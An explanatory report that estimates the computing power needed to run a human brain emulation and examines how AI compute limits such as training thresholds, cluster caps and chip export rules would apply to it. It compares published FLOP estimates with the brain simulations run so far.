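# Compute requirements of running brain emulations under limits designed for AI training

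## What a brain emulation is and what limits on AI compute measure

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Science fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Nobody has built one of a human brain. Running one would take a great deal of computing hardware, very likely the same chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to restrict those chips and what developers may do with them. Some of these restrictions are law, and others exist only in treaty drafts. Whether they would also stop an emulation, intentionally or not, depends on how much computing the emulation needs and what each limit measures.

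### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain does its fast signalling with neurons, cells that pass electrical pulses to one another. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the usual simplified account, in which a neuron continuously adds up its inputs and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold. The spike, a pulse of about a millisecond, travels down the neuron's output fibre (the axon) to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it causes a small voltage change in the receiving neuron. Excitatory synapses push that neuron toward its threshold, and inhibitory ones push it away.

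Most writers put the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion, but this figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, found that another group using the same method on five female brains got an average of 67 billion, and concluded that the true figure could be between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty has little effect on compute estimates, changing them by less than a factor of two. The number of synapses matters more. According to the review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, makes about 7,000 synapses, for a total of roughly 150 trillion. Synapses therefore outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, and most of the numbers that a brain model has to store describe synapses.

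Neurons also fire rarely by computer standards. Some sensory neurons in a fruit fly can exceed 200 spikes per second, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) calculated from the fly's oxygen consumption, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that its neurons cannot average more than about 4 spikes per second. A program that computes only when a spike arrives can save compute by skipping the time between spikes.

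Activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over longer periods the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. Learning and new memories depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Leaving plasticity out of a model saves computation. The resulting frozen emulation, whose synaptic strengths never change, would keep what the original brain had learned by the time of the scan but form no lasting memories afterwards.

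Besides plasticity, a modeller must choose how to represent each cell. Of the common options, the point neuron, a single unit with no internal shape, takes the least compute. In the best-known version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one voltage rises with input, leaks back toward rest, and resets after each spike. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own equations for the ion channels, the pores that let charge cross the cell membrane. Some researchers suspect that a faithful model would have to follow individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details are necessary central and unresolved. The answer has a very large effect on the compute required. Published estimates for a human brain in real time range from about 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, and reach about 10^43 if the model has to follow single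 molecules.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the distinction between simulation and emulation that the field still uses. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation produces those results by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

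Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a stricter definition. If a brain in state x(t) receives input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, gets the same inputs, and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. They argue that real brains are noisy, so if the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, the copy does something the original might equally well have done, and nobody could tell the difference in practice.

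Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a diary. A language model trained on a person's entire diary may imitate their style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Legally, the diary model is also an ordinary AI system trained on text, so limits on AI training clearly apply to it, but models that copy the brain's mechanism are harder cases.

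A virtual fly that walks is weak evidence that the model controlling it works like a fly's brain. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons wired according to a real fly's connectome (the complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections), with learning, plasticity and hormonal changes largely missing. A handful of these neurons steered separate controllers that the team had trained to imitate walking. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a project begun in December. The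 team had connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the 2025 report, agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

As of late 2026, no human emulation exists and the small-animal models are partial. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity and plasticity, and finds no existing model that has them all. A frozen emulation would lack plasticity by design. Stanford scientists have announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*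 (2026), they have yet to collect the five years of data they would train it on. The model sounds closer to a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and its training would probably count as AI training.

Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer run of a model of neural tissue, faithful or not. This looser sense is more useful for estimating compute, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether or not the model's wiring is right.

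### FLOP, FLOP/s and number formats

Computers handle most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine does it. A slow machine can therefore perform a large number of FLOP if it runs for long enough.

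The usual unit for comparing AI hardware is the Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Other chips are rated in H100-equivalents, so one number can give the total capacity of a mixed collection. An H100 running nonstop at that speed would do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and 3 × 10^22 in a year.

That rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, but brain simulators have mostly used 32 or 64 bits because they add up very small voltage changes over a great many time steps. A 16-bit format stores a number with about three significant decimal digits, a 32-bit format with about seven, and a 64-bit format with about sixteen. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, so AI chips are specialised for them. The same H100 reaches only about 67 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and about half that in 64-bit. If a brain simulation needs 32-bit arithmetic, a regulator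 who counts H100-equivalents therefore credits it with about fifteen times the arithmetic it can get.

Brain emulations may be limited more by memory and the speed of the links between chips than by arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that these two are the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations. By their figures, simulating a mouse brain needs around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what any single GPU in their comparison held. The number of chips a simulation occupies can therefore be a poor guide to the FLOP it uses, and a simulation may reach a limit on one long before a limit on the other.

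### Three ways to limit compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators can govern AI through computing power, or "compute". AI systems have become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, and the compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010. A regulator who knows how much compute went into a model therefore has a rough idea of what it might be able to do. Chips are also easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to take back. Inspectors can count chips, and owners can stop other people from using them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes it difficult to hide. Chip production is concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips on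 lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and that thresholds will need revising as algorithms improve.

A cumulative threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US developers to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act also uses a cumulative threshold. In both cases, exceeding the threshold triggers duties such as reporting and safety testing, while some treaty proposals would make the threshold a cap. This kind of limit doesn't depend on the machine's speed, so a modest cluster that trains for a year can reach the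 same total as a huge one that trains for a week.

A cluster cap limits how much chip capacity can be connected or housed together, whatever it is used for and for however long. The 2023 order had a mild version that required reporting of any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Stricter proposals would put much smaller clusters under supervision. Sastry and colleagues discuss building the cap into hardware, using chips that can connect to only a limited number of others.

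Limits on performance per chip apply earlier, when chips are sold. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. The rules measure a chip by a metric that combines its speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes, and they make exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. A Chinese neuroscience institute that wants a restricted chip for brain simulation is subject to the same rule as a Chinese AI company.

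### Where an emulation fits badly

Legislators could set a threshold on cumulative compute because AI training ends. Sastry and colleagues describe a life cycle in which developers first train a model, using a large amount of compute, and then deploy it, after which each use takes very little. Running models for millions of users takes more compute in total than training them, but it happens in many small pieces that are hard to trace, and a dangerous model may do damage before anyone notices it running. Legislators therefore focus on training, which is a single large, visible event that happens before deployment.

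A brain emulation has no obvious training run, because its abilities come from the scanned brain. There may be a stage of fitting the model to recordings, which somewhat resembles training, but after that the emulation simply runs at a roughly steady number of FLOP/s. If it runs long enough, its total FLOP will pass any fixed limit, so the first question is whether a law counts those operations at all. A law that counts only training is hard to apply to an emulation that learns, because the emulation adjusts its own parameters as it runs, which is close to what training means. A copy whose parameters are frozen resembles a deployed model, although both may be copies of the same person doing almost the same arithmetic.

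The reason for counting FLOP is also weaker for emulations. More training compute tends to produce a more capable AI model, but more compute for an emulation, at a fixed level of detail, lets it live longer or think faster. Running for another decade would make the emulated person cleverer only in the way that another decade of life usually does. Cluster caps and chip limits avoid the problem of time because they apply to hardware, regardless of how long it runs. Their effect on emulations depends on how large a machine one emulation needs and which chips can run it.

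Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. An emulation would need large-scale computing, and whether it counts as AI is debatable. The recommendation also depends on being able to tell AI computing from non-AI computing. Most data centres host both, and Sastry and colleagues point out that separating them would require owners to monitor and report what runs on their machines, which would reduce privacy.

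## Estimating the compute one emulation needs

Most published figures for the compute of a brain emulation come from the same short sum. The modeller counts the neurons and synapses, works out how much arithmetic each needs for one second of brain activity, and adds the two products:

FLOP/s = (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron) + (synapses × FLOP per update × updates per second)

This estimate is for an emulation running in real time. An emulation running at a tenth of that speed needs a tenth of the FLOP/s but the same number of FLOP per simulated second.

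The calculations below use 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and these counts add little uncertainty. The compute needed per neuron or per synapse is much less certain, because it depends on how much biological detail the modeller includes.

The number of updates per second depends on the time step. A simulator can't track a voltage continuously, so it recalculates it in small time steps. A common choice is 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates per second. A one-millisecond step cuts the arithmetic by a factor of ten but makes spike timing less precise.

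### Point neurons

Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes between 4 and 40 FLOP, according to the operation counts that Zanichelli and colleagues collected. At the top of that range, one neuron needs 40,000 FLOP/s and 86 billion neurons need 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Four H100s could supply that at their rated speed.

Synapses need far more compute than neurons. In the alpha function, a simple but reasonable model of a synapse, each arriving spike produces a current that rises and then fades. The computer stores two numbers per synapse and needs at least four operations to update them at each time step. Four operations, 10,000 times a second, for each of 170 trillion synapses come to 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times what the neurons need. The total is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^17 with one-millisecond steps.

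This combination of neuron and synapse is the first of two scenarios in the 2025 report, whose authors call it a simplified lower bound.

### Five-compartment neurons

A neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, branching fibres that can do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Simulating this requires a neuron model with multiple compartments. The second scenario in the 2025 report uses five, each with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted to the giant nerve fibre of the squid in 1952. The equations describe the sodium, potassium and leak currents through the membrane, with variables for how far each kind of channel is open.

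Simulating such a neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s, about 86 times as much as the point neuron. This looks reasonable, since it works out at 690 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a few hundred to well over a thousand for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. Simulating 86 billion of these neurons takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The synapses in this scenario follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then refills, so a burst of spikes temporarily weakens the synapse's effect. One update takes 8 FLOP, so each synapse needs 80,000 FLOP/s and all synapses together need 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Adding the neurons brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, of which synapses account for 98%.

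A web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rounds the human figure to 10^19 FLOP/s and gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, which is 50 to 100 times the 10^14 in the full report. The lower mouse figure seems to leave out the synapses, since it falls within the 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s needed for 70 million neurons at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s each. A single chip would therefore not be enough to run a mouse brain in real time at this level of detail with this method.

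Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity, so they describe frozen emulations. They also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the second scenario may be far too simple, because a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. If the compute per compartment stays the same, 500 compartments per neuron would require 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the neurons alone, more than the five-compartment scenario requires for the whole brain.

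### Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom made this kind of estimate in 2008 for a series of levels, each adding detail to the one before. Their lowest estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s, is for a model that follows only the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. A network of spiking neurons needs 10^18. The next level, called electrophysiology, adds ion channels, ion concentrations and currents and needs 10^22. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products and needs 10^25. Levels that include proteins and their arrangement inside the cell need up to 10^30, and following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

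The roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where participants took an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. Most thought the answer lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. AI Impacts' page *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS for the three levels they found most plausible. Even for people who had thought about the problem at length, the plausible range spanned a factor of ten million.

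The poll is also weak evidence. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended the workshop. Attendees are more likely than most neuroscientists to think brain emulation is possible, and perhaps that it is possible without simulating every protein.

Carlsmith also found that the 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking networks doesn't match the method used for the other levels. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, that method gives 10^19. If the brain has 170 trillion synapses, as more recent counts suggest, it gives 1.7 × 10^18, which is closer to the published number. The point-neuron sum above gives 7 × 10^17 with the same time step, so 10^18 is a fair round number for this level, even if Sandberg and Bostrom reached it by mistake.

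The electrophysiology level is harder to reconcile with newer work. It needs about 700 times as much compute as the five-compartment scenario, although both include ion channels. The 500-compartment brain needs less than 1/200 as much compute as the electrophysiology level. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in detail, estimated in 2012 that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would need only about 10^18 FLOP/s. Some of the disagreement is about how finely to divide the cell and how often to update each part, and nobody has a faithful emulation of any animal that could settle it.

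The estimates agree better at more detailed levels of simulation. Markram's later figure for a real-time molecular simulation, about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^30. But no plausible computer could run a brain at these levels. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover at most a few microseconds, while ion channel processes can take milliseconds or even seconds. They expect people building emulations to use molecular simulation to work out the parameters of coarser models, not to run a whole brain. That is a sensible guess about what people will build, but it doesn't show that the coarser models would be faithful.

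### Computing only when a spike arrives

The estimates so far, for both point and five-compartment neurons, assume a clock-driven simulation, in which the computer updates every synapse at every time step. This is wasteful because neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second, while a simulator with 0.1-millisecond steps updates each synapse 10,000 times per simulated second. In more than 99.9% of these updates, no spike has arrived.

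An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This works for a Tsodyks-Markram synapse because its variables decay exponentially between spikes, so the program can calculate in one step how far each has decayed since the previous spike. It then adds the effect of the new spike, passes the resulting current to the receiving neuron and stores the time of the spike.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, counts the operations a synapse needs per spike. Three exponential decays take about 75 FLOP, the effect of the spike takes 6, delivering the current takes 2, and bookkeeping takes about 10. The total is a little over 90, which the memo rounds to 100. At one spike per second, a synapse updated only when a spike arrives needs 100 FLOP/s, while a clock-driven synapse needs 80,000, or 800 times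 as much. At three spikes per second, the ratio is about 270.

Compute for the whole brain doesn't fall by that much, because a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron's voltage changes all the time, whether or not a spike arrives, and the computer still has to update it at every step. The neurons therefore still need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The synapses drop to 1.7 × 10^16 at one spike per second, for a total of 3.2 × 10^17, which is 44 times less than the clock-driven version. If neurons average five spikes per second, the total is 3.8 × 10^17. Even if synapses needed no compute, the total would fall by a factor of only about 47.

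In the five-compartment scenario, the saving is smaller than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, judging by their own figures for the compute a neuron needs. Their description does fit point neurons. Alpha-function currents are simple to sum, so the computer can keep one running total per neuron and add to it whenever a spike arrives, using perhaps 10 FLOP each time. At one spike per second, 170 trillion synapses then need 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The neurons add 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the per-neuron figure used above, or 2.6 × 10^16 at the 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues use at the low end of their mouse estimate. The total is between 5 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the clock-driven figure.

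Event-driven updating also changes which biological details take a lot of compute. Doubling the number of compartments adds 2% to the compute needed for the clock-driven five-compartment brain but nearly doubles it for the event-driven one. The method saves very little compute in the 500-compartment brain, since its neurons need 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s however the synapses are updated. If a faithful emulation has to model dendrites in fine detail, event-driven updating will not help much.

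### Testing the 2026 memo's figure

The memo is mainly about whether emulations could help with the risks from advanced AI, and it needs an estimate of the compute required to run one. Its estimate, 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, is the most detailed published attempt to reduce the compute required by the five-compartment scenario. The estimate needs checking because Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the appendices, including the one that contains the calculation.

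The starting figure of 1.4 × 10^19 is correct, and so is the 98% share for synapses. The memo then adjusts the figure in three steps. It doubles it to add long-term plasticity, which gives about 3 × 10^19. It divides that by 10 to 50 for event-driven updating, with 25 as the central guess. It then halves the result on the assumption that the simulation can use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The central estimate is 6 × 10^17. Each step has a problem, although the problems partly cancel.

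The optimistic factor of 50 for event-driven updating is slightly too high, because the neurons would limit it to 47 even if synapses needed no compute. The pessimistic factor of 10 includes hardware slowdowns that don't add arithmetic. Graphics chips are bad at the scattered memory access that event-driven simulation requires, and sending spikes between chips causes delays. The memo's "effective FLOP/s" therefore measures how much chip capacity the simulation ties up, and the total counted under a legal limit on operations would be lower.

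**Lower precision.** Changing from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed. The memo therefore shouldn't halve its FLOP/s estimate for lower precision. It then counts the same gain again when it converts the halved estimate, 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, into chips. It divides by the H100's 16-bit speed for this kind of work, 130 trillion FLOP/s, and gets about 5,000 chips. Counting the gain once gives about 9,000. The mistake doesn't affect the memo's final chip count, because the memo finds that the number of chips an emulation needs depends on memory rather than arithmetic.

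A simulation also may not be able to use 16-bit numbers where it matters. A neuron at rest has a voltage of around −65 millivolts, and near that value neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0625 millivolts apart. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds the voltage often changes by less than half of that, so the change would be lost to rounding. Programmers can partly avoid this by storing the difference from the resting voltage, or by using 32 bits for the sensitive variables, as the memo suggests. But in an event-driven emulation most of the arithmetic is for updating neurons, which is where the sensitive variables are used.

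**Plasticity.** The memo doubles its compute estimate to account for plasticity, then divides by the event-driven factor. This order assumes that the computer can skip updates for plasticity as easily as for ordinary signalling. The assumption holds for some kinds of plasticity, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger or weaker according to which of its two neurons fired first. The computer needs to update the synapse only when one of those neurons fires, which adds about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Slower processes, such as the growth of new synapses over hours or days, need an update once a second at most and add even less.

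Calcium is the difficult case because its level inside a synapse changes continuously, and in many models that level decides whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. The memo's doubling comes from tracking calcium, which implies about 8 FLOP for each update of the calcium level. Updating it 100 times a second for every synapse would add 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and 1,000 times a second would add 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Updating it at every 0.1-millisecond step would add 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and eliminate the whole saving from event-driven updating.

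How often an emulation must update a synapse's calcium level depends on the biology. Calcium takes about a millisecond to rise and 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall, so 100 updates a second would track the fall but miss the rise. In some simpler models, the level jumps with each spike and then decays on a fixed curve, so a program could skip the time between spikes, as it does for the synapse's other variables. That doesn't work if the modeled calcium also depends on the dendrite's changing voltage. Neuroscientists don't yet know which kind of model an emulation would need to form memories as the original brain did.

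Adding the parts separately gives a cleaner estimate than multiplying and dividing the total. The neurons need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the synapses 1.7 × 10^16 and spike-timing plasticity another 1.7 × 10^16. Including calcium brings the sum to about 5 × 10^17 at 100 updates a second, or 1.7 × 10^18 at 1,000. The memo's central figure of 6 × 10^17 remains reasonable, though more by luck than because of its method. However, 2 × 10^18 is a better upper end than 10^18.

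The estimate so far leaves out glia and neuromodulators. Carlsmith reports that the brain has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. If each one took as much compute to model as a five-compartment neuron, they would add 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That would barely change the clock-driven total but would nearly double the total for a frozen event-driven emulation. This figure is probably too high, since most signalling between glia is slower than a spike and needs fewer updates. Neuromodulators also act slowly, so they may need little compute even if they are very hard to model correctly.

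The memo also suggests deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses. This would save a lot of memory but very little arithmetic, because the event-driven synapses account for only about 5% of the FLOP in a frozen emulation. No one has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still behave properly without the deleted synapses.

### Carlsmith's estimate answers a different question

People often quote a much lower number, 10^15 FLOP/s, as the computing power of the human brain. Its best-known source is a report Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help forecast when AI might match people. After speaking to more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

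Much of Carlsmith's evidence comes from a version of the same calculation in which synapses need compute only when a spike arrives and neurons need very little. The physicist Max Tegmark multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and one spike per second, and allows one operation each time a spike crosses a synapse, which gives 10^15 operations per second. Others assume more spikes or more work per spike. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible on this approach.

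He gave less weight to a second approach, which starts with the compute needed for a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, and from this got 10^14 for the whole brain.

Carlsmith estimates how much compute is "enough to perform tasks." A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Any program that produces good enough outputs counts, however it works inside. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out properties such as consciousness, or being the continuation of a particular person. He compares this to estimating how many bricks you need to bridge a river by counting the bricks in the only bridge you have seen. That many would be enough, but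 someone could build a different bridge with fewer.

An emulation, however, has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it can do. Carlsmith considers requiring the system to work in a brain-like way, but sets this aside because it is hard to say without being arbitrary how brain-like the system must be. For emulation that is the central problem, and Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation are possible answers to it.

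Carlsmith's figure is not a lower bound for emulation either. An emulation would perform the brain's tasks, so it would need at least the minimum compute those tasks require, but Carlsmith estimated an amount that would be enough and did not try to find the minimum. If point neurons turned out to be sufficient for a faithful copy, emulating a brain and matching its abilities would take similar amounts of compute, since an event-driven point-neuron brain needs around 10^16 FLOP/s. The amounts would differ if finer details matter to who a person is but not to how well they can do a job. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made separate estimates in 2005, giving 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second for matching the brain's functions and an upper bound of 10^19 for simulating a personality.

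Emulating the brain can take more operations than the brain itself could physically perform. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can perform at most around 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith, who discusses this limit, thinks that matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to take more than that. An emulation at the metabolome level would use 1,000 times as much. This is not a contradiction, because simulating a system can take far more computation than the system performs. For example, simulating a glass of water molecule by molecule takes a vast amount of arithmetic, although the water isn't computing anything.

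The 2026 memo treats the gap between 10^15 and the biophysical figures as a hint that emulations could be made to run on much less compute, for example by training a neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. Such a network would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and producing it would be ordinary AI training.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, treated his figures as tentative and warned that the experts he interviewed probably leaned towards lower estimates. He also noticed that neuroscientists tended to disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some began with a simple model and wanted a reason to add anything to it, while others began with the full complexity of the cell and wanted a reason to leave anything out. This disagreement explains much of the range in the table below. AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s,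 some of which did not look credible to its researchers.

### FLOP/s by level of detail

All figures are for one human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Main omissions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program that performs the brain's tasks (not an emulation) | 10^15; 10^13 to 10^17 plausible | The brain's own mechanism | Carlsmith |
| Average activity of neurons or groups | 10^15 | Individual spikes | Sandberg and Bostrom |
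| Point neurons, event-driven, frozen | 5 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 | Dendrites, plasticity, neuromodulators, glia | Neuron costs from Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Point neurons, clock-driven, frozen | 7 × 10^17 (1 ms steps) to 7 × 10^18 (0.1 ms steps) | Dendrites, plasticity, neuromodulators, glia | Neuron costs from Zanichelli and colleagues; Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18 |
| Five compartments, event-driven, frozen | 3 to 4 × 10^17 | Plasticity, neuromodulators, glia | 2026 memo, recalculated |
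| Five compartments, event-driven, with plasticity | 5 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 | Neuromodulators, glia | 2026 memo, recalculated |
| Five compartments, clock-driven, frozen | 1.4 × 10^19 | Plasticity, neuromodulators, glia | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Five compartments, clock-driven, with plasticity | 3 × 10^19 | Neuromodulators, glia | 2026 memo |
| 500 compartments, event-driven, frozen | 3 × 10^19 | Plasticity, neuromodulators, glia | Scaled up from five compartments |
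| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | Metabolism, proteins | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | Proteins | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Proteins and their arrangement in the cell | Up to 10^30 | Behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | Quantum effects | Sandberg and Bostrom |

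## Checking the estimates against simulations already run

The estimates in the table above count only arithmetic, not memory or the links between chips. Several teams have now simulated networks with roughly as many neurons as a human brain, so we can check how much this omission matters. None of these networks copies a real brain's wiring, which affects memory more than arithmetic.

### The largest runs

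*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists the earlier record-holding simulations. On 63,504 nodes of Japan's K computer, a network of 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses took 322 seconds to compute one second of activity, a real-time factor of 322. On an IBM Blue Gene/Q machine, a network of 65 billion very simple neurons and 16 trillion synapses ran at a real-time factor of 388.

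*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a later simulation by the same group, at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their Digital Brain has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, in steps of one millisecond. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The 2026 memo gives the speed as 1/120 of real time, but that is the result for 30 spikes per second, far above the one to five typical of the cortex. At a realistic rate, each second of brain activity would take 65 seconds or a little less to compute.

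The largest run with detailed neurons covers only the cortex of a mouse. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced it with the Allen Institute in November 2025. The model has 9 million neurons, each with many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. It spans 86 connected brain regions (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*) and ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

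The simulation with the most synapses to date used CerebroSim, a program from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulating 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes. Quadrupling the number of nodes gave 94% of the ideal speed-up.

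| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 63,504 nodes | Real-time factor 322 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | Real-time factor 65 to 119, depending on firing rate |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s (estimated) |
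| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

### Comparing the arithmetic

CerebroSim's rate falls inside the range estimated above for an event-driven brain of point neurons, 5 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate is for a brain running in real time. Feng and colleagues report that the main simulation took about 2,900 seconds to compute, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered. If it ran ten times slower than real time, a real-time run would need ten times CerebroSim's rate, and the estimate would be too low.

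The Fudan group measured the Digital Brain's performance by time to solution, so there is no published FLOP/s figure to use here, but the operation counts above give a rough estimate. With one-millisecond steps, 86 billion point neurons need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP for each simulated second. At 7 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per delivery, 47.8 trillion synapses add about the same amount. Each simulated second took 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs, so the total comes to about 7 billion FLOP/s per GPU, while modern GPUs are rated in trillions. The real count was probably higher, because each neuron in the Digital Brain has four types of synapse and a source of random noise, but even ten times as much arithmetic would have left most of each GPU's capacity unused.

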